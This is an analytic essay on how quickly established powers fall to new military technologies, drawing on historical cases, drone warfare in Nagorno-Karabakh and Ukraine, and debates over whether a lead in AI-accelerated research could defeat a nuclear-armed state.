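All of these theories treat the new weapon as a fairly distinct thing, like a battleship or a bomb. Ding and Dafoe, in *Engines of power*, study electricity, a general-purpose technology that improved many activities across the economy. They argue that such technologies change armies in many small ways and make arms factories more productive, but that both effects take decades.

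Electricity gave armies and navies searchlights, telephones, radio and electrical control of guns, rather than the electric weapons people at the time expected. One magazine predicted in 1911 that by 1950 invisible currents would blow up ammunition stores from a distance. American industry did not take up electricity on a large scale until the 1920s, four decades after the main inventions. The leading armed forces adopted key applications widely only just before the First World War, others took until the 1920s or later, and radar arrived later still.

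Ding and Dafoe also dispute the view that general-purpose technologies help weaker countries catch up. Russia was the first to jam enemy radio in battle, in 1904, and it kept pace with Britain in submarines. But it lacked Britain's electrical industry and fell behind in using electricity more widely. By their calculation, Russia did not reach Britain's 1910 output per person until 1930. A country can copy one device and still lack the engineers, factories and power stations it would need to use many others.

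Britain in 1858 fits this account well, since its main advantage over France was its industry. Soviet factories played a similar part after 1941. The Soviet bomb fits less well, because a poor and partly ruined country built it by giving one project first claim on its resources. But the bomb is a narrow technology by Ding and Dafoe's definition, so they can accept it as an exception.

A general-purpose technology that develops slowly can still contribute to a very fast defeat. Radio grew out of decades of electrical development, and in 1940 it helped Germany defeat France in six weeks. In such cases the delay Ding and Dafoe describe occurs during preparation, so we can infer very little from it about how long a war will last once one side has combined the pieces.

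### Armies that block reform

The Ottomans beat the Mamluks with better infantry and guns, but were later slow to reform their own army. *Strong Armies, Slow Adaptation* (Kadercan 2014) uses the Ottoman case to show what Horowitz's theory leaves out. By Horowitz's criteria, the Ottoman state should have adapted easily in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, because it had enough money to copy European drill and tactics and a disciplined infantry, the Janissaries, already used to firearms.

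Kadercan argues that the Janissaries were too powerful politically to be reformed. He thinks an army can block reform when its members both identify with the corps above everything else and are needed to keep the ruler in power. The Janissaries had trained together from boyhood and promoted their officers from within. Most of them lived in the capital, where they could put a sultan on the throne or remove him. They refused systematic drill, and later the bayonet, because both would have changed how they trained and fought.

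The Janissaries resisted sultans who tried to get around them. Osman II was only considering reform when they rose against him in 1622, and he was killed. In the eighteenth century, Mahmud I wanted to expand a European-style artillery unit from 300 men to 10,000, but Janissary opposition kept it at 300. Selim III built a new army of about 25,000 men, and in 1807 the Janissaries destroyed it and forced him from the throne. Large-scale reform began only after Mahmud II had their barracks shelled in 1826.

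European rulers of the same period mostly hired mercenaries or raised troops for a season. These men had no common interest to defend, and their commanders competed for the ruler's favour, so they had reasons to try new methods. When strong standing armies appeared, civilian institutions could usually control them.

The Mamluks fit Kadercan's theory even better than the Ottomans do, because the cavalry that kept the sultan's gunmen weak also supplied most of the sultans. Japan fits too, since thorough reform came only when a new government abolished the samurai's privileges. The Royal Navy had a strong identity, but no British government depended on it to stay in office, so Kadercan would not expect it to block ironclads.

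France is harder to explain this way. Its army could not threaten the government in the 1930s as the Janissaries threatened sultans, but it still adapted slowly. China had several regional forces that did not help one another, rather than a strong central army. Even where the theory works, it predicts slow adaptation rather than quick defeat. The Mamluks lasted less than eight months after their first defeat by Selim, while the Ottoman Empire survived for more than two centuries after it began to fall behind. This difference depended largely on geography, how many enemies could reach the capital, and whether those enemies wanted to destroy the state.

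### Larger samples and the decline of conquest

Few large studies measure how fast established powers fall. The closest evidence concerns which side fights better. Ding and Dafoe cite Michael Beckley's analysis of hundreds of battles and wars between 1898 and 1987, which found that countries with more productive economies were more effective in war. That supports the idea that a country's industrial base matters, but it doesn't show how quickly the stronger side wins, since an effective army can still take years to win.

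The evidence on how often states disappear is better. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal defines "state death" as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. In *The Return of Conquest?*, she reports that a state died every three years on average between 1816 and 1945, and that about a quarter of all states died violently at some point. There were about a third as many states then as now. If there were about 65, each had roughly a one in 200 chance of dying in any given year.

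Since 1945, attempts to take over whole countries have become rare. RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025) calls Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine an outlier because it was an attempt to capture an entire sovereign state. But *The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (2020) finds that attempts to conquer parts of states remained far more common than earlier studies had recognized.

Most of the powers in the table faced an enemy that wanted to conquer them or replace their government, and nearly all of those conflicts took place before 1945. A state that falls behind today is less likely to face such an enemy, so it may have more time to catch up. We cannot assume this will last, because we don't know how much of the decline in conquest came from the norm against it and how much from nuclear weapons or American power. A large enough military advantage might also make conquest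 attractive again.

### What the comparison cannot prove

Six pairs are too few to establish a cause. A factor with no effect would have a one in two chance of matching the outcome of each pair, and a one in 64 chance of matching all six. With eight such factors to try, the chance that at least one matches all six is about 12 percent, if they are independent. So exposure's record is encouraging but could be luck. Hindsight also makes it look better than it is, because we know that Germany failed to hold the centre of the Soviet Union, and that knowledge influences the score.

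Division has a similar problem, because people often desert a ruler who seems to be losing. Syrian cities surrendered to Selim after the battle of Marj Dabiq, when holding out had become dangerous. Some of the division in the table therefore resulted from defeat. Division that existed before the fighting is better evidence. Khayr Bey had changed sides before the battle, and Tlaxcala was already hostile to the Mexica when the Spanish invaded.

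The cases also leave out weapons that failed. Hundley (1999) estimates in *Past Revolutions, Future Transformations*, a RAND Corporation study, that failed military revolutions have probably been as common as successful ones. Including the failures might show that even badly exposed and divided states usually survive a new weapon, because most new weapons do not work well enough to threaten them.

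Some of the predictors could have been observed in advance, geography most easily. Anyone with a map could see that Edo was exposed to warships and that Moscow was far from the German border. But knowing the geography did not guarantee a correct forecast. German planners knew the distance to Moscow in 1941 and still expected a quick victory. Access and cost can also be judged fairly well in advance from records of arms purchases, factories and tax revenues. Old rivalries within a state are usually public knowledge, though secret deals like Khayr Bey's are not.

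Hundley thinks outsiders can often see a military revolution coming. He suggests watching the specialist press, the arms market, weaker armed forces trying to leap ahead, and dominant ones trying to discredit an idea. But he finds that the value of a new method is often in doubt until someone proves it in battle.

This may be why the technical gap is such a poor predictor. Observers can count ships and tanks before a war, but they can't easily see how well an army or navy will use them. That is why so many expected China to beat Japan in 1894.

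## Drones and AI in war since 2020

Azerbaijan and Armenia had similar ground equipment when they went to war in 2020, so counting their tanks would have been a poor way to predict the outcome. Azerbaijan won in six weeks with the help of drones it had bought from Turkey and Israel. Russia and Ukraine have since used drones on a far larger scale, but neither has defeated the other in nearly five years.

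### Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020–2023

Nagorno-Karabakh lies inside Azerbaijan's recognized borders, but its population was mostly Armenian. Armenian forces captured it and several surrounding districts in a war that ended in 1994, and an unrecognized Armenian government ran it from then on. Azerbaijan attacked on 27 September 2020. The war lasted 44 days, according to CSIS's *The Air and Missile War in Nagorno-Karabakh*. Russia brokered a truce on 10 November, under which the Armenians gave up most of the territory they held and about 2,000 Russian peacekeepers arrived to guard the rest.

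Two kinds of drone did much of the damage. The Turkish TB2 circles for hours and fires small guided munitions. The Israeli Harop is itself a munition that circles until it has a target, then dives into it. European Security & Defence (2021) puts the price of a TB2 at about $3.5 million and a Harop at about $70,000, and attributes most Armenian casualties to these drones and the ones that found targets for them. The leader of the Armenian-run region, Arayik Harutyunyan, admitted that drones had done great damage to his troops in the last days of the war, according to the Topchubashov Center, an Azerbaijani think tank.

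Kofman (2020), in *A Look at the Military Lessons of the Nagorno-Karabakh Conflict*, calls Azerbaijan's use of drones a "tactical sensation", but the drones faced weak opposition. Armenia relied on dated Soviet air defences, and Turkey had lost many TB2s in places like Libya, according to an analysis in The Moscow Times (2020). Hecht (2022), in *Drones in the Nagorno-Karabakh War*, concludes that advanced air forces have very little to learn from the war. In Hecht's view, the novelty was that a poorer army could now create a serious threat from the air.

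Hecht also warns that both governments' figures are unreliable. Nine days after the war ended, a senior Armenian general resigned and said all of the defence ministry's statements had been lies. Independent researchers counted losses from photographs and video instead, but drones film their own strikes, so these counts probably overstate the share of losses caused by drones.

Azerbaijan also needed soldiers to take ground. PISM, a Polish research institute, notes that Azerbaijan successfully used small groups of special forces. In early November Azerbaijani troops captured Shusha, a hilltop town overlooking the region's capital, and the truce followed within days. Marín Delgado (2021), in *Guerra de drones en el Cáucaso Sur*, thinks drones were key to the victory, but that Azerbaijan also had to integrate them into its forces and change its doctrine. The Caucasus specialist Tom de Waal, in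 Gulf News' *Azerbaijan’s drones owned the battlefield in Nagorno-Karabakh*, calls Turkey's intervention decisive.

The Armenian government in Karabakh survived for almost three more years. In December 2022 Azerbaijan began to block the only road to Armenia, and food and fuel ran short. Azerbaijan attacked again on 19 September 2023, and the Karabakh authorities agreed to disarm the next day. More than 100,000 people fled to Armenia, and the Karabakh government dissolved itself at the end of the year.

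The defeat time was 44 days if we count to the loss of most of the territory, or just over three years if we count to the end of the government. Drones helped wreck the Armenian army in 2020. The final collapse took one day largely because the region was small and cut off and the Russian peacekeepers did not defend it.

### Drone production and casualties in Ukraine

The typical drone in Ukraine is far cheaper than a TB2. Many drones at the front cost several hundred dollars, according to The Star's *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026). The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone steers the small aircraft using live video from its camera, and usually flies it, with its explosive, straight into the target.

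Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army based partly on 38 interviews, reports that seven Ukrainian companies were making about 5,000 drones a year in 2022. By 2025, more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million FPV drones a year, 900 times as many.

Ukraine has kept buying more drones. *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry* (Powers, 2026) reports that by October the ministry had ordered 5.5 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 and received almost 3.7 times as many. Factories may have expanded more slowly than deliveries grew, because many had spare capacity. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk et al., 2026), a study for the French institute Ifri, estimates that the government could afford only about a third of what Ukraine's arms industry could make.

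Kostiuk and colleagues also estimate that drones caused under 10 percent of casualties in 2022 and 70 to 80 percent by 2025, citing an interview with a Ukrainian drone commander. A Latvian intelligence service gave the same 70 to 80 percent range for both armies in January 2026, according to AzVision's *Drones caused 3 out of every 4 Ukraine war casualties* (2026). Jack Watling of the British defence institute RUSI attributed two thirds of Russian equipment losses in a single year to drones.

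Ukraine's defence ministry publishes a count of Russian casualties from drones. ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026) reports 302,000 between January and 25 October, with a peak of 33,989 in March. The ministry says it has every strike on video and that Brave1, a government technology agency, verifies them.

This count is hard to reconcile with other Ukrainian figures. Re: Russia, an analysis website, reports that Ukraine's General Staff put all Russian casualties in May at nearly 34,000, the highest monthly total of the year to that point. If both numbers are right, drones caused nearly every Russian casualty in March, a much larger share than in other estimates. Some of the videos may show the same soldier twice, or men the General Staff did not count. Ukrainian units also earn points for confirmed hits, which gives them good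 reason to report as many as they can.

The former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has given an even higher figure of 95 percent (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*), but this is drones' share of strikes, and many strikes hurt nobody.

### Radio, jamming, cable and onboard targeting

In the spring of 2022 Ukrainian soldiers flew commercial drones by radio and spotted Russian columns up to 10 kilometres away. Russia responded with truck-mounted jammers, which drown out a drone's control signal with noise. By the autumn the Ukrainians had added amplifiers and remote antennas. First-person-view (FPV) drones arrived early in 2023, and Kostiuk and colleagues describe how jammers shrank that year from multi-ton trucks to devices of 1 to 30 kilograms. Pilots then moved to other frequencies. Molloy reports that most drones used the 868 and 915 megahertz bands in 2023, but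 by 2025 they used frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz, a wider range than the available jammers could cover.

The next step was to replace the radio link with a hair-thin fibre-optic cable that the drone unwinds as it flies. The cable carries the pilot's commands and the camera picture, so there is no radio signal to jam. On 7 March 2024 the Ukrainian radio expert Serhiy Beskrestnov identified Russian drones of this kind, and Ukrainians copied them a week later.

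Catching up on fibre-optic drones took a week for a prototype but many months for useful numbers. One Ukrainian manufacturer told Molloy that the company had built such a drone in 2022, when 500 metres of cable cost $1,000. Russia increased production from November 2024, while Ukraine had more trouble scaling up. By January 2026 both sides' fibre-optic drones typically reached 15 to 25 kilometres. The cable makes a drone heavier and slower and can snag on trees. Soldiers now also shoot at these drones with shotguns.

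Onboard targeting is another way to counter jamming. A small computer with its own camera locks on to the target and steers the drone for the last few hundred metres, where jammers or hills often cut the radio link. More drones began to carry simple versions in 2024, and by 2025 some could pick out targets on their own.

Weapons that depend on satellite navigation also lost much of their value. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* gives Ukrainian military figures for GMLRS, an American guided rocket. Nearly 70 percent of the rockets hit their targets in 2022, about 30 percent in 2023–24 and often only 8 percent in 2025, as Russian air defences and jamming improved.

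A supplier can end an advantage even faster than an enemy can. Russia began fitting drones with Starlink satellite terminals on a large scale in January 2026, according to ISW's *Russia's Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign*, but lost access to the network on 1 February.

### Attrition without a breakthrough

To break through as Germany did in 1940, an attacker has to gather tanks, infantry and supplies near one part of the front. Drones make this very hard to do unseen. ISW's *Ukraine's Intermediate Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* describes a "kill zone" reaching 15 to 25 kilometres from the front, in which drones endanger any person or vehicle. Soldiers move through it in groups of two or three. These groups can slip through gaps in the line, but Re: Russia points out that an army can hardly supply a large force sent in after them.

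Both sides have this ability, so a new drone usually makes the enemy's attacks harder without making its owner's attacks much easier. They also buy many of the same Chinese parts and copy each other's ideas, so neither side has much time to exploit a lead.

A Russian attack in November 2025 suggests how much Ukrainian drones hold back Russian forces. Dense fog blinded the drones near the city of Pokrovsk for several days, and Russia attacked with a column of vehicles that Molloy thinks the drones would normally have destroyed.

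Drones only partly explain the deadlock. SCEEUS's *Strategic positional deadlock* (2026) dates its start to 2023, when minefields and artillery did much to stop Ukraine's offensive. It also argues that neither side has been able to build up the reserves needed for a decisive victory. Ukraine has had Western weapons and money throughout, and both countries have much territory behind the front.

The front has moved slowly. OSW (2026), a Polish research centre, found that Russia kept the initiative in the war's fourth year but achieved no strategic breakthrough. Russian advances largely stalled in 2026, according to The Kyiv Independent. Some commentators called the stall a turning point, but Meduza's *Panic in the rear* (2026) cautions that an advantage in drones is not the same as a strategic breakthrough. Kofman, in Arch Frontline's *The main danger not the Russian advance but the air terror*,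 sees no real chance of a Russian breakthrough in the foreseeable future but thinks it is too early to say Ukraine is winning.

Both sides have also turned to targets far behind the front. Molloy reports that Ukraine launched 110 long-range drones in January 2024 and 7,000 in March 2026, and hit at least 15 Russian oil refineries in the first five months of 2026. Estimates of Russia's lost refining capacity range from a third to nearly 40 percent, and some come from Ukrainian officials. The main new defence is interceptor drones, which ram or shoot down other drones. Ukraine made 100,000 in 2025. Russia has meanwhile added jet-powered drones to its attacks, according to *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026).

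### What armed forces use AI for

In Ukraine, AI mostly speeds up work that people still direct. Kostiuk and colleagues find that human operators keep control of lethal decisions, and that Ukrainians use the term "AI" loosely. The simplest targeting modules only track a patch of contrast in the camera image. More advanced ones use machine learning to distinguish types of object, which helps them stay locked on in cluttered surroundings.

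In intelligence work, AI sorts through more video, satellite imagery and intercepted radio than analysts could review. In August 2025, Ukraine officially introduced Delta, a system that combines reports from many sources on one map. Its software scans drone footage for enemy vehicles and passes likely targets to commanders.

Planning software is less developed. The Ukrainian company Swarmer sells a program that takes an objective set by a person and plans routes and timing for several drones. Units using it typically fly three to eight drones at once. In 2025, NATO's military command bought a version of Maven, a system from the American company Palantir, to help its staff with intelligence, targeting and planning. According to Powers, Britain and Ukraine have agreed to use battlefield data to develop AI drone swarms.

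Most of the numbers about these systems come from the people who make or buy them. Swarmer's software has learned from more than 82,000 combat missions, the Saker Scout drone can reportedly recognize 64 types of target, and an October 2025 news report said Delta spots enemy equipment in two seconds. These figures describe what went into a system or what it can do, but don't show how often it is wrong or how many more targets an army hits because of it. More useful evidence comes from Kostiuk and colleagues, who found that even modest aiming software raised hit rates against moving vehicles. Full autonomy is further off. One of Molloy's interviewees, whose brigade used 14 kinds of interceptor drone, said manufacturers were working on fully autonomous ones but were "not there yet".

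### Why armed forces are slow to adopt AI and drones

Wealthy countries can buy most of this technology, but many struggle to use it. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), draws on interviews with senior national security officials and experts, who often named adoption as the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former US secretary of the navy, compared the military to a person at a feast whose "jaw is wired shut". Another interviewee said, "We don't have an information gap, we have a visceral belief gap." Jack Shanahan, who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, described leaders torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it cannot add four-digit numbers.

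These are opinions, mostly from Americans, and OpenAI has a commercial interest in faster adoption. But Molloy found similar problems in Australia, where work on drones is fragmented and depends on individual initiative. Australia regulates small, cheap drones as heavily as crewed aircraft. Ukraine, which is much poorer, has created a separate branch for unmanned systems, trained specialist operators and added company-sized drone units to its brigades.

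The comparison supports the organizational part of Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, though Ukraine was fighting for survival, and Australia might also move faster in a war.

Countries already at war still need access to drone parts. Molloy describes an almost total dependence on China for some of these, including magnets, motors and processors. Chinese export restrictions could therefore slow production on both sides, however well their armies have learned to use drones.

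## Whether a lead in AI could quickly defeat a nuclear-armed state

In Ukraine, each side usually copies or counters the other's new drones within months, so neither stays far enough ahead to win. Some writers expect a lead in AI to matter more, because AI can do research, including on weapons and on better AI. If AI did this research fast enough, a country a few months ahead might field weapons that its rivals would need decades to develop without such AI. The hardest test of this argument is whether that country could defeat a rival with nuclear weapons.

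### How a lead of months could become decisive

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known early version of the argument in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series. He thought human-level AI was plausible by 2027 and might then improve so quickly that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) traces this reasoning through his essays and similar writings and calls it the "dominance doctrine".

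The argument begins with AI taking over AI research. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. They point out that even if this made AI research only ten times faster overall, a decade of progress would take a year.

The same AIs could then work on other technologies. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate how much research effort it would take to fit a century of technological progress into a decade (*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, 2025). They assume that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the speed of progress, because people duplicate one another's work. By their estimate, going ten times faster would require about 21.5 times the research effort at the start. Discoveries also get harder to make, so effort would then have to grow by about 40 percent a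 year to hold that pace, reaching roughly 600 times the original level by the end of the decade.

MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI research effort was already growing at least 25-fold a year. Better methods let the same chips do about ten times as much work each year as the year before, and the supply of chips for running AI grew about 2.5-fold a year. In their conservative scenario, growth slows to fivefold a year once AI has matched all human researchers, but total effort still passes 600 times the old level in about four years. Because research also needs equipment and slow experiments, they allow for needing ten times more effort, and still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

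New designs also need factories. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect robots to replace the human labour that now limits production, letting factories build more factories. They think growth would start slowly because people would have to build the first capable robots. In 2025 they compared the dexterity of general-purpose robots to that of an extremely drunk person. If automated factories could double in number every two years when all of them built new factories, but only three quarters did, the total would double about every two and a half years. They think growth could eventually become much faster than that.

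Finally, the leading state would have to turn its research and factories into power over other states. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its rivals in most disputes but could not prevent nuclear retaliation. With a "strategic monopoly", it could prevent retaliation too, which Aschenbrenner thought was achievable. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a state that alone had superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all mental work) to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. But the conquistadors needed huge native armies and more than two years to defeat the Aztecs.

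### A six-month lead at different speeds

Suppose that country A is six months ahead of country B in AI and in all the research that AI speeds up. Both want a weapon that would take ten years of research at the old pace and three more years to build in useful numbers. B reaches every stage six months after A. If only the research gets faster, the results are:

| Research speed | What six months is worth at the old pace | A has the weapon after | B has it after |
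|---|---|---|---|
| old pace | 6 months | 13 years | 13.5 years |
| 2 times faster | 1 year | 8 years | 8.5 years |
| 10 times faster | 5 years | 4 years | 4.5 years |
| 50 times faster | 25 years | 3.2 years | 3.7 years |

When research runs 50 times faster, A's six-month lead equals 25 years of progress at the old pace, about the time between the last fighter biplanes of the First World War and the first jets. As proponents of the dominance doctrine argue, the gap in capability keeps growing as research accelerates. But if B follows the same path, it still gets the same weapon six months after A, so A has to win within six months or find a way to hold B back.

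Production time also matters a lot in this example. Making research 50 times faster instead of 10 times faster brings the weapon forward by less than a year, because building it still takes three years. If research and production were both ten times faster, A would have the weapon after about 16 months. A could also start using its first few weapons before the three years of production were up, but it would then have only a small force with which to win before B caught up.

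### What METR found at Anthropic

The best recent evidence on whether AI speeds up AI research comes from METR, an organization that tests AI models. Between August and October 2026, its staff spent 11 weeks examining research at the AI company Anthropic, where they reviewed internal performance data, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace. According to Lorica (2026), *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

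According to Lorica, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 if one includes other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore cannot check much of the reasoning.

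Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that doubling the pace of AI progress is more impressive than it sounds, because researchers' own work must speed up by much more than two times. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. AI improves through better methods and more computing power. If only the methods improve faster, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If their own work and their experiments matter equally, the required speed-up in their work is the square of two to three, or about four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra's rough estimate of the speed-up required at present is ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

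Cotra expects this to compound, since better AI would speed up researchers even more. But if Cotra is right, bottlenecks have limited the gain so far: researchers working ten times faster have made AI progress only twice as fast, in a field where most experiments run on computers. Weapons research also needs materials, prototypes and test flights, so it would probably gain less from the same AI. METR's finding is good evidence for the first step of the argument for a decisive advantage, but provides little evidence about the later steps.

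### Access and cost

Rivals can already get AI that is nearly as good as the leader's. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from Chinese companies and are some months behind the best closed ones. Pruet and colleagues note that only a few countries produce the most advanced models, but many groups are not far behind. But companies also have stronger models that they have not released. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration at Anthropic is much clearer when one includes its unreleased models. The true gap may therefore be larger than public comparisons suggest.

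Falling prices also help followers. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare an OpenAI model that cost $20 per million tokens (short pieces of text) in late 2022 with a better model that, less than three years later, cost about $0.04. They estimate that costs fell about tenfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 million today would cost about $10,000 in two years. No earlier weapon became cheaper so quickly. But the leader benefits from the same fall in prices and can spend its savings on running more AI.

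The number of chips may therefore matter more than the price of any one task. A country with a copy of the leader's best model but a tenth of its chips could run only about a tenth as many AI researchers. Some of the leader's extra work would be duplicated, so on MacAskill and Moorhouse's assumptions, ten times the research effort gives about 5.6 times the speed.

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Hendrycks and colleagues want stricter controls, because a company abroad could buy chips under a licence and send them on to China. They propose that sellers report every transfer, that more inspectors check where the chips are, and that chips shut down if moved to a forbidden country. Effective controls would lengthen the leader's window. Such controls need cooperation from other countries, as the Brussels Act did for rifles, but far fewer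 companies make advanced AI chips than made rifles.

Theft could shorten a lead. A thief who copies a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, has the finished model. By contrast, the Soviet Union still had to make plutonium after Klaus Fuchs gave it the design of a bomb. Hendrycks and colleagues think that a single unknown flaw in a phone or an office messaging program would be enough to spy on most AI companies. A country that stole a model would still need chips to run many copies of it.

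A large nuclear power is in a better position than Sokoto was against Britain. It can probably get useful AI within months, though perhaps not enough chips to keep up with the leader.

### The case for slow change

Some sceptics of a fast shift still expect AI to be powerful. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI a transformative general-purpose technology, but expect the pace of its effects to be limited more by how quickly people and organizations change than by how quickly AI improves. As Lorica notes, much of METR's evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, and such tasks are rare in war.

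Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are. Iskander Rehman makes a related argument in a piece for the Modern War Institute, drawing on Ding's work on how slowly such technologies spread. He argues that a state's ability to absorb AI on a large scale may matter more than inventing it first, as it did with tanks in 1940.

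War also limits what intelligence can achieve. Weisiger argues that opponents learn to be unpredictable, so even a perfect strategist loses a significant share of the time. Dispersed and well-hidden defenders are hard to defeat however clever the attacker is, and even if an AI finds the way through their positions that minimizes losses, those losses may still be heavy. An AI that is new to war would also have blind spots that an enemy could discover. Some critical computer systems are not connected to outside networks, which makes them hard to attack from a distance. Heavy firepower on the battlefield would keep destroying an army's AI-guided equipment, and the output of its factories would limit how long it could keep attacking.

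Weisiger also doubts that AI propaganda could divide a country against its rulers. People would still have their own interests, and they might resist more strongly if they suspected that a foreign AI had written the messages. Deep divisions helped bring down the Mamluks and the Aztecs, but their enemies mostly exploited grievances and ambitions that already existed.

This is a strong case against a sudden battlefield victory, and it fits the evidence from Ukraine. It is less convincing against an advantage that a country builds over several years of faster research. Weisiger accepts that the gap between armies with modern AI and those without it would widen.

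### What AI could do that earlier weapons could not

No earlier weapon did much to speed up the development of other weapons. Tanks, for example, gave a state no advantage in developing submarines. Electricity improved many kinds of production, but people still had to do the research. AI could do some of that research, so a lead in AI could become a lead in missiles, sensors, ships and factories at the same time. Rivals would then have to counter many new weapons at once. The British admirals of 1858 had to counter only the ironclad.

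AI might also do some of the work needed to adopt it. In earlier cases, armies had to train thousands of people to use a new weapon, and those people often had reasons to refuse. A company that has trained an AI to plan supplies or find targets can copy it to every unit that has the computers to run it. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) gives a small example from the arms industry. American defence contractors pay more for engineers with security clearances because they are scarce, but an AI would need clearance only once, however many copies the contractors ran.

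Copying AI weakens the historical reason for expecting slow adoption, but it does not remove every obstacle. A military still has to decide to trust the AI, give it access to secret information and change its chain of command. An officer corps that feared for its position could block those decisions, as the Janissaries blocked drill. Copies also share their faults, so an enemy who found a way to fool one could fool all of them until someone fixed the problem, whereas a trick that works on one human commander may fail on the next.

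### Warning time

Governments will probably find it hard to tell how far ahead a rival is. American officials learned of the first Soviet atomic test because paper filters on aircraft caught radioactive dust. Rehman thinks AI is unlikely to produce any equivalent signal, and that even the leader might be slow to recognize its own breakthrough. Pruet and colleagues warn that an AI could make an important discovery inside a small data centre without anyone outside being able to detect it.

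Experts with good access to the data can disagree too. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered models from mid-July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thinks they may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say such capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

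Physical projects are much easier to see than research. A country that wanted to disarm a large nuclear power would probably have to launch many satellites and build thousands of interceptors, so its rival might have years of warning about the equipment even if it knew nothing about the research. In the historical cases, however, warning did little to predict who survived, and the shogunate mostly failed to use the ample warning it had.

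Faster technological progress would also leave less time to act on a warning. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last century at ten times the speed, with the Cuban Missile Crisis lasting 31 hours, to show that people and governments would not speed up with the technology. Pruet and colleagues give a military example. If AI sped up progress in submarine detection tenfold from 2030, then before the last of the US Navy's twelve new submarines first deployed, the science would be fifty years beyond what the Navy might expect at the end of the submarines' planned lives.

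### Could AI make a disarming strike affordable?

Exposure, meaning how easily an attacker could reach and hold a state's political centre, was the best predictor of how quickly a state fell in the historical cases. A nuclear-armed state gets most of its protection from its ability to retaliate after an attack, so an attacker would have to remove that ability to gain a decisive advantage. Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argues that AI could make this possible by the mid-2030s.

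Pimpale argues that retaliatory forces survive mainly because destroying them all would cost too much, not because it is physically impossible. An attacker would have to find submarines and mobile launchers, destroy silos before their missiles launched, and intercept any missiles that survived. Pimpale measures the difficulty with the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much one side must spend to offset each dollar the other spends. Suppose a missile costs $1 million and the interceptors needed to stop it cost $10 million. The side defending against missiles must then spend ten dollars for every dollar its rival spends on them. If the interceptors cost only $100,000, it must spend ten cents. A country far ahead in AI might cut its own costs like this while its rival's stayed the same.

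This illustration requires interceptors to become a hundred times cheaper, but Pimpale predicts only a tenfold fall in the cost of military hardware. A tenfold fall would make the two sides' costs equal rather than reverse the ratio, though equal costs could still be enough for an attacker with a much larger economy.

Even a tenfold fall in cost is uncertain. Pimpale uses the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, to show how much of the cost is mental work. Research and administration make up about 50 to 70 percent of their spending, so if AI did all of that for free, their costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. The remaining savings would have to come from manufacturing and components. Pimpale gives some reason to expect them. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000 but may contain only a few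 thousand dollars' worth of parts, because most of the price covers design and testing.

Missile defence greatly improves an attacker's odds in a first strike. With a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 weapons, an attacker has only about a 37 percent chance of destroying them all. If interceptors also stop 90 percent of the surviving weapons, the chance that nothing gets through rises to about 90 percent. A leader would still face a one in ten chance of losing at least one city, and a single mistake about all the enemy's submarines could make the strike fail.

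### Cheap countermeasures and untested weapons

Rehman agrees that AI could improve the search for submarines and mobile launchers, but argues that it would also help the side hiding them. Underwater drones could imitate a submarine's signature, and AI could fill an enemy's sensors with false information. Russia and Ukraine already use large numbers of decoys to draw fire. Rehman therefore expects leads in finding or hiding weapons to be short and hard to judge while they last.

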